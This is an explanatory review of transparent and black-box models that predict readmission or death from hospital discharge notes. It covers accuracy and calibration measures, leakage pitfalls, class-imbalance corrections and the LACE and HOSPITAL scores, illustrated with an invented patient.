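# Transparent and black-box models for predicting patient outcomes from hospital discharge notes

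## The prediction, the two kinds of model, and how accuracy is measured

When a patient leaves hospital, a statistical model can estimate the chance that the patient will return within a month or die within a year. The model uses the coded record, the discharge note, or both. The coded record, or structured data, holds age, diagnosis codes, laboratory values, drugs and earlier admissions. The discharge note, or discharge summary, is written by a clinician at the end of the stay. Some models are points scores that a nurse can add up by hand. Others are transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. A hospital that wants a model its clinicians can understand needs to know how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by choosing one.

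### What a discharge note contains

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, asks that a discharge summary include the reason for hospitalization, significant findings, procedures and treatments, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions for the patient and family, and the attending physician's signature. Chatterton, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Primary Care Physicians' Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries*, point out that the writer decides how to express and organize this information. The federal rule, eCFR's *42 CFR 482.24*, requires the outcome of the stay, where the patient goes next, and provisions for follow-up care.

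The content of discharge notes varies a good deal. Chatterton and colleagues interviewed 20 Californian primary care physicians, who complained of long documents full of day-by-day hospital detail, pasted-in orders that no longer applied, and unexplained drug changes. *What makes a "successful" or "unsuccessful" discharge letter?* analyses a British sample in which 94% of letters gave the reason for admission and 89% a diagnosis, but only 64% gave a plan for the family doctor. Omissions are therefore weak evidence for prediction, since a patient whose note doesn't mention living alone may well live alone.

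### Who wants a risk estimate, and why

Hospitals cannot follow up every patient closely, but a risk estimate could help them decide which patients should get nurse follow-up, remote monitoring at home, or programmes that help them keep to their medication (He, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative Study of Structured and Narrative EHR Data for 30-Day Readmission*).

The timing of that help matters too. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 617,841 discharges from 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals. Patients were readmitted within 30 days after 16.3% of discharges (the national estimate is about 13.3%), and 68% of these readmissions came in the first two weeks. The researchers also considered a hospital that could help only the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk. In that group, 74% returned within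 30 days, compared with 43% of the 20% at highest risk. Assuming follow-up prevented one readmission in five, the hospital would need to help about seven patients in the top 5% to avoid one return. The researchers call the numbers based on this assumption illustrative.

US hospitals also have a financial motive. Since October 2012 Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has cut payments to hospitals with too many readmissions. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the calculation on its page *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. The programme covers heart attack, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, heart failure, pneumonia, coronary bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacement. For each, CMS divides the hospital's predicted rate of unplanned readmission by the expected rate, and counts a ratio above 1 as excess. It compares each hospital with others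 that treat a similar share of patients on both Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, and caps the cut at 3% of base payments. A rule summarized in CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) will add readmissions after sepsis to the calculation in fiscal 2030.

Medicare's readmission penalties are common but mostly small. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* that 2,334 hospitals, or 80%, are losing some payment in fiscal 2027, the first year the data include patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare. A year earlier, 70% of hospitals faced a cut below 1% and about 8% faced a larger one (Becker's Hospital Review, *CMS: More hospitals to face higher readmission penalties in 2026*).

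### Which outcomes the models predict

Most studies predict 30-day readmission, meaning a new hospital admission within 30 days of discharge. The other usual target is death within 90 days or a year. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) includes a test on both 30-day readmission and one-year death, and compares the results with scores already in clinical use. Researchers predicting death after discharge have to leave out patients who died in hospital. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) reports that including them inflates the measured accuracy because their deaths are very easy to predict.

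Readmission has no single definition. The Medicare programme counts a return to any applicable acute care hospital but leaves out some planned returns. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (Najafi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) counted every later admission in one Boston hospital's records, planned or not. He, Li and colleagues used records from the same hospital but counted only returns through the emergency department. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* acknowledges that researchers cannot tell planned returns or transfers from unplanned ones in MIMIC-III, an older set of that hospital's intensive care records.

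The choice of patients differs as well. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, which describes a language model built at NYU Langone in New York, also draws on MIMIC-III. A later NYU paper, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, leaves out rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care notes. *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* (2025) covers adults with mood or psychotic disorders at four hospitals of one health system. The share of patients who return ranges widely across these datasets:

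| Patients | Share readmitted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals | 16.3% | Alkayali and colleagues |
| Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV), 267,491 discharges | 15.3% | Alkayali and colleagues |
| Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV), 422,622 admissions | 20.1% | Najafi and colleagues |
| Boston intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 6% | *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* |
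| NYU, with exclusions | about 11% | *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* |
| Psychiatric patients, four hospitals | 22% to 34% | *Aspect-Oriented Summarization for Psychiatric Short-Term Readmission Prediction* |

Both MIMIC-IV rows come from the same hospital and database. Their rates differ by almost five percentage points because the two groups of researchers selected and labelled the stays differently.

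### An invented patient

The patient and note below are invented for worked examples. She is 68 and came in through the emergency department. She stayed five days, has a Charlson comorbidity score of 2 (a weighted count of chronic illnesses), and had made one emergency visit in the past six months.

> *Invented discharge note*
>
> 1. Admitted through the emergency department with breathlessness and fluid overload after missed dialysis sessions.
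> 2. Five-day stay; dialysis cleared the fluid and breathing returned to normal.
> 3. Lives alone.
> 4. Team advised a stay in rehabilitation; patient declined and is going home.
> 5. To resume outpatient dialysis; family doctor to see her within one week.

The coded record contains the length of stay, the emergency admission, the Charlson score and the earlier emergency visit, which are the four inputs to LACE, a readmission score that hospitals have long used. The missed dialysis, the refusal of rehabilitation and the lack of anyone at home appear only in her note. He, Li and colleagues argue for using notes because social circumstances and worries about whether a patient will follow the plan are hard to capture in coded fields.

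### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers in this field call models "interpretable" in three senses, and a buyer who confuses these senses may not get what was promised.

A model is transparent if a person can read and check its whole calculation. With LACE, a clinician can add up the invented patient's points on paper, see that the emergency admission contributed some of them, and object if the record is wrong. A small logistic regression is also transparent. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

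A black box with readable features takes inputs that each have a clinical name, but combines them in a way nobody can trace. Najafi and colleagues built 23,430 such inputs, including disease categories, drug ingredients and counts of abnormal laboratory results, and call the resulting model interpretable. Their best version passes these inputs through 300 boosted decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A clinician can learn which groups of inputs matter most across all patients, but cannot work through one patient's prediction. Logistic regression on the same inputs would not be transparent either, because transparency depends on a model's size as well as its type, and a sum of 23,430 terms is too long to read.

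In the remaining sense, a second method explains a black box's prediction after the fact, which is called a post-hoc explanation. *Hospital Re-Admission Prediction Using Named Entity Recognition and Explainable Machine Learning* describes an early case, in which Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on clinical notes and then ran a separate statistical test to find the words most closely tied to readmission. SHAP, a more common method, assigns each input a contribution to the prediction. He, Li and colleagues had a language model write out its reasoning and presented that text as interpretability. The stated reasons may not have produced the prediction, even if the text reads like a doctor's reasoning. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on transparent models instead of black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

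Published comparisons often change both the inputs and the type of model, which makes it hard to tell how much transparency affects accuracy. He, Li and colleagues report an AUROC (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.72 for a transformer that used discharge notes and 0.65 to 0.67 for models that used coded data. Those coded-data models included boosted trees, which are also black boxes, so the gap reflects the difference between notes and codes more than the difference between black-box and transparent models. Najafi and colleagues used the same inputs and patients for both models and got 0.741 from boosted trees and 0.705 from logistic regression. That gap of 0.036 comes from how each model combines its inputs, but neither model is transparent at that size.

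### Measuring how well a model ranks patients

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how often a model scores a patient who returns to hospital above one who does not, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model scores five patients. The two who later return to hospital have scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the three who stay out have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each patient who returns with each who stays out gives six pairs. The patient with 0.6 outscores all three who stay out, and the patient with 0.4 outscores all but the one with 0.5. The model has put five of the six pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

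An AUROC of 0.74 therefore means that the model orders about three in four such pairs correctly. The figure depends on the patients as well as the model. Within one hospital, the boosted trees of Najafi and colleagues reached 0.79 among patients under 40 and 0.67 among those aged 85 and over. *Paging Dr. GPT* calls it "highly problematic" to compare scores across studies that used different data, which is a reason to distrust any ranking of models assembled from separate papers.

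AUROC also gives little sense of how many false alarms a care team will face, which precision and recall address. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return, and recall is the share of returning patients whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes this trade-off. In the five-patient example, a threshold just low enough to flag the first returning patient flags nobody else, so precision is 1. Flagging the second returning patient too means flagging three patients in total, two of them correctly, so precision falls to 0.67. The average of these two precisions, a standard estimate of the AUPRC, is 0.83, which equals the AUROC here only by coincidence.

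The two measures diverge when readmission is rare. If each of the three patients who stayed out is replaced with ten identical ones, 2 patients in 32 return, about the 6% rate in the MIMIC-III notes. The AUROC stays at 0.83 because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs has not changed. But twelve people must now be flagged to catch the second returning patient, so the AUPRC drops to 0.58.

A random ranking gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the readmission rate, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that rate. On MIMIC-IV, Najafi and colleagues report 0.441 and Alkayali and colleagues report 0.436, but the readmission rates in their data differ, so these scores are 2.2 and 2.9 times what chance would give.

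### Whether the predicted risks are right

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20% should be readmitted. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. The five scores above average 0.4, which matches the observed rate of two readmissions among five patients. Halving every score would leave the patients' order, and therefore the AUROC and AUPRC, unchanged, but the model would then predict one readmission where two occurred.

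Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a team phones the 20 highest-risk patients each week, the model only has to rank patients correctly. The predicted risks themselves must be accurate if the team sends a nurse to everyone above a 30% risk, or if a doctor tells a patient her chances.

Common training methods can spoil calibration. Because most patients are not readmitted, researchers often discard some of those who weren't, or give extra weight to those who were. Suppose 20% of patients are readmitted and a researcher discards enough of the others to make the two groups equal in size. This quadruples the predicted odds of readmission for every patient. A patient with a true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, gets predicted odds of 1 to 1, or a risk of 50%. He, Li and colleagues discarded patients this way and Najafi and colleagues used weights, and neither group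 lists calibration among its measures. Their AUROCs can still be sound, but their models' outputs need checking before anyone reads them as probabilities. Recalibration, which adjusts the scores to local rates after training, can often fix this.

Alkayali and colleagues report accuracy more fully. For 30-day readmission at the Mayo hospitals, they give an AUROC of 0.796, an AUPRC of 0.515, an average predicted risk of 16.5% against an observed rate of 16.3%, and a calibration slope of 0.985. A slope of 1 is ideal, and one well below 1 would mean that the high predictions were too high and the low ones too low.

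### One Boston hospital

Most published comparisons use MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a series of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Any researcher who completes a training course and signs a data use agreement can use it. MIMIC-III covers intensive care patients, and MIMIC-IV covers hospital stays from 2008 to 2019. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 MIMIC-IV patients, with three underscores replacing each name, date or other identifier. Few hospitals share notes, and open data let researchers check each other's work on the same patients.

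Much of the evidence describes one hospital's patients and how its staff write notes. In the psychiatric study, readmission rates ranged from 22% to 34% across hospitals in the same health system. A single hospital's records also omit returns to other hospitals. If another hospital admitted the invented patient a week later, a study based on MIMIC would count her as not readmitted. Medicare's measures do include unplanned returns to other acute care hospitals, but only after stays for six conditions and procedures, and hers is not one of them.

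In a review of intensive care models, *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of recent studies that developed a model used MIMIC, and that only 2% of the studies they reviewed had reached clinical integration. In another review, *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had tested only 84 of 572 models at a hospital not involved in building them. In those tests, AUROC fell by 0.037 on average. Those models forecast sudden deterioration in intensive care and used no notes, so the figure may not apply to predictions made at discharge. Still, it is about the same size as the 0.036 difference between boosted trees and logistic regression within the Boston data.

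## Setting up the task so that the record does not give away the answer

Researchers build these models from finished records, which contain facts that nobody knew when the patient left hospital. If such a fact gets into the model's inputs, or if the inputs state the outcome, the model will score better in the study than it could on a ward, a problem called leakage. Researchers can prevent most leakage before any modelling starts by choosing carefully when the model makes its prediction, which patients to include, what counts as the outcome, which data the model may use, and how to divide patients between training and testing.

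### The moment of prediction

Discharge is the natural time to make a prediction, but the discharge note often hasn't been written by then. Craig, Arias and Gillman (2017), in *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes*, trained a neural network on notes from 141,226 stays at a Florida hospital and reached an AUROC of 0.70. They acknowledge that doctors wrote 40% of the notes after discharge, so the model could not have scored those patients as they left.

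Discharge summaries can be completed long after the patient leaves. Hoyer, Odonkor and colleagues, in *Association Between Days to Complete Inpatient Discharge Summaries With All-Payer Hospital Readmissions*, studied 87,994 discharges from Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore in 2013 and 2014. The median time from discharge to the attending physician's signature on the summary was eight days, and 42.8% of the patients who were readmitted came back before their summary was complete. A model that needed the signed note would have run too late to predict those readmissions, and a note finished after a patient's return may mention it. The hospital allowed 30 days for the summary at the time and later cut the limit to 14, so other hospitals may be quicker. An unsigned draft may also exist earlier. But if the invented patient's note took eight days, the model could not run until after the visit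 to her family doctor planned for the first week.

To deal with this, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, predicted death among cancer patients in MIMIC-IV within 90 days of discharge or of the summary becoming available, whichever came later. They excluded anyone who had died by that start date. The same rule could exclude many readmissions, because 68% of those in the Mayo Clinic data came in the first two weeks. A hospital that wants a score on the day of discharge has to test its model using only the text and data its system had stored by then.

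### Which patients to include

Deaths in hospital are easy to predict from discharge notes because the notes state them. It is worth checking whether a study excluded patients who died in hospital before accepting very high scores on discharge notes, such as those in ClinicRealm, which compares language models with conventional ones.

It is harder to decide whether to include patients who are discharged to a hospice. In the test data of Zhan and colleagues, 149 of these 176 patients died within 90 days. They made up 3% of the records but 16% of the deaths. Without them, the AUROC of a language model that read only the note fell from 0.858 to 0.840. The hospice destination is known at discharge, so using it isn't leakage in the strict sense. But a team that has just arranged end-of-life care learns nothing from a high predicted risk of death, so the lower figure is a better measure of what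 the model adds.

Requiring a note also changes who is in the study. Najafi and colleagues included 422,622 admissions, with or without a discharge summary. An earlier MIMIC-IV study they compare their results with required a summary and included 303,571. The studies also differ in other criteria, but the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to attribute a small difference in AUROC to the use of notes rather than codes.

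### What counts as the outcome

Maryland collects readmission data from the whole state, so Hoyer and colleagues could count readmissions to other hospitals, which a single hospital's records miss. Of 14,248 readmissions, 77.4% were to Johns Hopkins and the other 3,221 were elsewhere. Johns Hopkins would have calculated a readmission rate of 12.5% instead of 16.2% if it had used only its own records.

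Labelling patients who returned to another hospital as "not readmitted" barely changes the AUROC. Suppose these patients had the same spread of risk scores as those who returned to Johns Hopkins. They would make up about 4% of the group labelled "not readmitted", and a model with a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear to score 0.74. Its predicted risks, however, would be too low by almost a quarter. If patients who live far away usually return to a hospital nearer home, the model would also learn to rate them as low-risk.

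Deaths after discharge cause a different error. A patient who dies at home on the fifth day can't be readmitted, so a plain readmission label counts the death as a good outcome and trains the model to treat some of the sickest patients as low risk. Craig and colleagues removed patients who died within 30 days. This removes the misleading labels, but hospitals can't apply the same rule at discharge because they don't yet know which patients will die. LACE avoids the problem by predicting early death or unplanned readmission as a single outcome.

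Labels at the end of a patient's record can also be wrong. Najafi and colleagues label every patient's last recorded stay "not readmitted", which sets 176,901 labels, one per patient, or 42% of the total. This label is wrong for a patient who returned to another hospital and misleading for one who died. It may also be wrong if the data stop less than 30 days after discharge, but this should be rare, because the records cover twelve years and less than 1% of stays would fall in the last month if admissions were spread evenly. Zhan and colleagues counted a patient with no recorded death as a survivor only if the records covered the full 90 days, and they had to drop very few people.

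If a study counts planned returns as readmissions, the discharge note can leak the outcome. For example, the note may include an instruction to come back in three weeks for the next cycle of chemotherapy. Medicare's rules, as Craig and colleagues describe them, don't count admissions for chemotherapy, radiation or an organ transplant as unplanned readmissions.

### Words that give the answer away

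A cut-off date for notes doesn't remove every giveaway, because doctors write down what they expect to happen. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a patient would go home the day after planned spine surgery. Notes from the day of surgery contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", which they tried to find and remove with a method they call AuditBERT-Discharge. The data covered 1,956 stays at one academic hospital, 438 of which ended the day after surgery. Predicting next-day discharge is not the same as predicting readmission, but the leakage works in a similar way.

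The researchers first fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a transformer already trained on clinical text, on the unedited notes. They then ran SHAP on the training notes to find the most influential words, and replaced any that also appeared on a prepared list of discharge terms with a blank. For example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" lost the word "tomorrow". Finally, they trained the same model again on the edited notes and tested it on unedited ones.

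They report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, transformer before masking | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.093 |
| Notes, transformer after masking | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.071 |
| Notes, word counts with logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.112 |
| Structured data, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.061 |
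| Structured data, random forest | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.048 |
| Structured data, boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.042 |

After masking, the transformer ranked patients slightly worse but had a better Brier score, most likely because its probabilities were better calibrated. It also became more cautious, as its precision rose from 0.61 to 0.66 and its recall fell from 0.68 to 0.57. Every structured model, including a logistic regression, did better than the transformer on all three measures in the table, before and after masking. Procedure codes and demographic data contributed most to the structured models' predictions. That is plausible for planned surgery, where the team knows the operation in advance, although a billed procedure code may reach the record later.

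The study is too small to settle much. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports a test set of 392 patients, of whom 88 went home the next day. With so few, an AUROC near 0.88 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way, so the drop of 0.03 could be due to chance. The researchers also did not try blanking out random words, which might have had the same effect. All the patients had the same kind of surgery at one hospital, whose doctors have their own habits of phrasing.

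The choice of notes may have leaked the answer. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For longer stays, they removed notes from the day before discharge onwards, which left several days of notes for someone who stayed a week. A note about the third day after surgery could therefore only belong to a patient who stayed longer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists this as a common leak, in which researchers cut the record at the event for patients who have it and use a longer stretch for everyone else. The remedy is to use the same window for all patients, fixed by a moment that doesn't depend on the outcome.

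The companion paper's results for models that combine notes and structured data also need caution. After masking, three tree-based models predicted that no patient would go home the next day, and they were right for 96% of patients. That implies that only 4% went home the next day, compared with 22% in the results before masking. The two sets of results can't describe the same patients, so the better Brier scores after masking are not evidence that masking works.

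It is also debatable whether to remove "likely home tomorrow". If the surgeon wrote it before the prediction, it is a legitimate expert opinion, and Cho and colleagues accept that their method can't separate such opinions from leakage. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that a "no time machine" rule, which bans information from the future, is too simple for cases like this. The choice should depend on whether the prediction would give the team any information beyond what it has already decided.

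### Billing codes that arrive late

Structured data can also leak the answer, mainly through diagnosis codes. According to MIMIC's documentation for its *diagnoses_icd* table, the hospital bills diagnoses on discharge, and trained staff determine them by reading signed notes. The codes therefore can't be complete until the notes are.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a logistic regression to predict death during a hospital stay from only that stay's diagnosis codes. Across 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions, it reached an AUROC of 0.976, better than published models that also used vital signs and laboratory results. This score is misleading because some of the strongest inputs were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which staff assign once the outcome is clear or close. The researchers also reviewed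 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict an outcome within the same stay, and found that 37 used that stay's codes as inputs.

The problem is milder for readmission. A code from the stay that has just ended doesn't reveal a later return the way "brain death" reveals a death, but the hospital may still not have the code when it needs the prediction. Najafi and colleagues use up to ten diagnosis codes and five procedure codes from the same stay, so a hospital could not run their model, as built, when the patient leaves. In their breakdown, administrative fields such as age, length of stay, insurance and discharge destination reached an AUROC of 0.70 alone, compared with 0.74 for all inputs. Dropping the codes should therefore lower the AUROC by at most about 0.04, and probably less, since drugs and laboratory results would remain.

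Simple scores can have the same timing problem. LACE includes the Charlson score, which is usually calculated from diagnosis codes, and the problem arises if those codes come from the current stay. A nurse can avoid it by counting the known illnesses in the invented patient's chart. For automated models, Ramadan and colleagues suggest using codes from earlier admissions, provided nobody has edited them since, or a dated problem list. They warn against relying on the "present on admission" flag, because coders add it after they have assigned the codes. Their general rule is to use the time when the record system stored each item, not the time of the event it describes.

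Laboratory results need the same check. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, notes that the laboratory table includes some tests taken when patients were not admitted to hospital. If researchers collect all of a patient's results without a cut-off time, they may include a blood test from a clinic visit a week after discharge.

### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

If researchers divide records into training and test data by stay, a patient with several stays can end up in both groups. Patients in Najafi and colleagues' data average 2.4 stays each. A large model can learn to associate a rare combination of illnesses with frequent returns, then score well when the same patient appears in the test data. Notes make this worse because doctors copy history from one to the next. If the invented patient came back, her second note would probably mention the first stay. If the second note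 were in the training data and the first in the test data, the training data would contain the answer.

The solution is to put all of a patient's stays in the same group, as Najafi and colleagues did. Ramadan and colleagues split the stays by admission date, then removed from the later groups anyone who also appeared in training. Splitting by date is closer to real use, in which a hospital trains on past patients and makes predictions for future ones, but the later groups then leave out the returning patients a hospital would also see.

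Readers often can't tell which method a study used. For instance, Craig and colleagues report the size of each group only as a number of visits. The systematic review *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* found only 23 studies that reported both the number of patients and the number of rows of data.

### Correcting risks after artificial balancing

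When researchers have balanced their training data, simple arithmetic can convert the inflated risks back. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Take a group of similar patients with a true risk *p*, and suppose the researcher keeps every readmitted patient but only a fraction *k* of the others. The odds in the training sample become *p* / (*k*(1 − *p*)), which is the true odds divided by *k*. Multiplying the model's odds by *k* reverses the change:

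corrected odds = predicted odds × *k*, where *k* = (true rate / (1 − true rate)) ÷ (training rate / (1 − training rate))

If 20% of patients are readmitted in practice but half of the training sample was, *k* is (0.2 / 0.8) ÷ (0.5 / 0.5), or 0.25. The risk is then the corrected odds divided by one plus the corrected odds.

| Predicted risk | Predicted odds | Corrected odds | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
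| 20% | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 6% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% |

Real data agree closely with the formula. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) built models to detect ovarian cancer in 3,369 women with a tumour, 20% of whom had cancer. They measured how far the log of the predicted odds had to shift to match the observed outcomes. Without balancing, the shift was close to zero. After they discarded women without cancer until the groups were equal, it was −1.50, with a 95% interval from −1.72 to −1.28. The formula gives a shift of the logarithm of 0.25, or −1.39.

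Balancing brought no benefit. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without it, and lowering the threshold for a positive result caught about as many cancers. Using the inflated risks to select women for treatment at a threshold of 30% or more was worse than treating nobody, because so many of the women selected had no cancer.

The same practice occurs in readmission research. *Evaluating machine learning algorithms to Predict 30-day Unplanned REadmission (PURE)* covers urology patients, 10% of whom had an unplanned readmission. The researchers raised that share to 36% for training. The formula corrects a predicted risk of 50% from such a model to about 16%. This correction is approximate because the researchers used SMOTE, a method that invents extra patients by blending the data of real ones. They split the data before balancing it, so no invented patient in the training set could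 be a blend of real patients in the test set.

The formula works best for random discarding and simple models. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) found in simulations that recalibration could not always correct the inflated risks. It is safer to train on the true mix of patients and choose a suitable threshold afterwards.

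### A checklist for reading a paper

- At what moment does the model make its prediction, and had the hospital's system stored every input, including the finished note, by then?
- Did the researchers leave out patients who died in hospital? If the outcome is death, do they also give a score without hospice patients?
- Could they count returns to other hospitals, and how did they label patients who died at home or whose records ended early?
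- Do planned returns count as readmissions? If so, a note or code may announce them.
- Do the diagnosis codes come from the stay itself or from earlier ones?
- Does the time window for the inputs depend on what later happened to the patient?
- Are there separate counts of patients and stays, and did each patient's stays remain together in the split?
- Did the researchers balance the training data? If so, look for a correction to the risks, and check that the test data kept the true readmission rate.
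- Is the score surprisingly high? Craig and colleagues cite reviews of 14 models for unplanned readmission across all conditions, with AUROCs from 0.55 to 0.79. A much higher figure may reflect an easier group of patients or better data, but leakage is the first thing to rule out.

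## Building a transparent model from structured data

Models built on the coded record range from those with four inputs, which fit on an index card, to those that pass tens of thousands of codes through hundreds of decision trees. Larger models tend to be more accurate, though often only slightly, and at some point a clinician can no longer check how the model calculated a patient's risk.

### Points scores: LACE and HOSPITAL

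LACE is named after its four inputs: length of stay, acuity (whether the admission was an emergency), comorbidity and emergency visits. Van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues built it in *Derivation and validation of an index to predict early death* (2010), using data on 4,812 patients discharged from 11 hospitals in Ontario. Within 30 days, 8% of the patients had died or had an unplanned readmission. The researchers collected 48 variables and kept the four that predicted this outcome independently of the others.

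| Input | Points | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 0 for less than a day; 1, 2 or 3 for one, two or three days; 4 for 4–6 days; 5 for 7–13 days; 7 for 14 days or more | 5 days: 4 |
| Emergency admission | 3 | Yes: 3 |
| Charlson score | Same as the score up to 3; 5 for a score of 4 or more | 2: 2 |
| Emergency visits in six months | 1 per visit, up to 4 | 1 visit: 1 |
| Total | 0 to 19 | 10 |

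A score of 10 corresponds to an expected 12.2% risk of death or readmission. In the half of the sample that the researchers held back for validation, 13.6% of patients with that score died or were readmitted. Hospitals often classify patients with 10 or more points as high-risk, so the invented patient is just inside that group. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* reports that 18.4% of patients in Singapore with 10 or more points had an unplanned readmission, compared with 4.9% of those with fewer.

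A clinician can inspect every part of LACE and see its weaknesses. If the hospital had sent the invented patient home after three days, her score would have dropped to 9 and her expected risk to 10.3%, even if she had left too early. The list of illnesses published with the score doesn't include kidney failure, so her two comorbidity points must come from something else, such as heart failure. LACE also doesn't account for her living alone. Van Walraven and colleagues tested that variable, but it added little because 24.4% of the patients who died or returned lived alone, compared with 23.3% of the others.

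The HOSPITAL score has seven inputs. Robinson and Hudali (2017), in *The HOSPITAL score and LACE index as predictors of 30 day readmission*, list its points:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Haemoglobin below 12 g/dL at discharge | 1 |
| Discharge from an oncology service | 2 |
| Sodium below 135 mEq/L at discharge | 1 |
| Coded procedure during the stay | 1 |
| Urgent or emergency admission | 1 |
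| Admissions in the past year | 0 for none or one; 2 for two to five; 5 for more |
| Stay of five days or more | 2 |

The invented patient gets two points for her length of stay and one for the emergency admission. If the hospital codes dialysis as a procedure and she had at most one admission in the past year, her total is 4 before any blood results are counted. A total of up to 4 points means low risk, about 5%, and 5 or 6 points means intermediate risk, about 10%. Low haemoglobin, which is common in dialysis patients, would move her into the intermediate group. At the Illinois hospital that Robinson and Hudali studied, only about one patient in ten had a haemoglobin test on the day of discharge, and they scored missing results as normal. A patient like her could be classed as low risk because nobody had repeated the test.

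Evidence on which score is better is mixed. Robinson and Hudali found an AUROC of 0.75 for HOSPITAL and 0.58 for LACE, but only 35 of their 432 discharges led to a readmission. LACE also gave more than three-quarters of the discharges 10 points or more, which would do little to help a team decide whom to phone. However, they cite a national study of Medicare patients in which the two scores had almost identical AUROCs, 0.675 and 0.680. HOSPITAL has been tested more widely, on more than 136,000 patients in six countries according to *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization*.

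The most dependable figure for LACE is an AUROC of 0.684 for death and readmission combined, from a million Ontario patients. In the original study, LACE predicted deaths much better than readmissions (0.79 against 0.68), so a hospital predicting only readmissions should expect the lower figure.

### Logistic regression

LACE is a logistic regression with its weights rounded to whole points. A logistic regression calculates the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum:

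log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *p* is the patient's risk, each *x* is an input, and each *b* is a weight estimated from past patients. Raising the constant *e* to the power of a weight gives an odds ratio, which is easier to interpret. In the regression behind LACE, the odds ratio for an emergency admission was 1.84, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 2.63. A patient admitted as an emergency therefore has 1.84 times the odds of dying or being readmitted, compared with a non-emergency patient who has the same length of stay, comorbidity and earlier emergency visits. That raises a 5% risk to 8.8% and a 20% risk to 31.5%.

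Van Walraven and colleagues converted the weights to points by dividing each one by the smallest and rounding the result. The smallest weight, for one Charlson point, is the logarithm of 1.21, or 0.19. The weight for an emergency admission is the logarithm of 1.84, or 0.61, which is 3.2 times as large and so becomes 3 points. Each LACE point therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.21. Rounding did not reduce accuracy among the patients used to build the model, where the AUROC was 0.70 for the regression and 0.71 for the points score.

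A logistic regression with a few dozen inputs is still readable, because a clinician can check the sign and size of every weight. But the weights describe patterns in the data, not causes. Each weight also depends on the other inputs in the model. For example, earlier admissions and earlier emergency visits overlap, so removing one changes the weight of the other.

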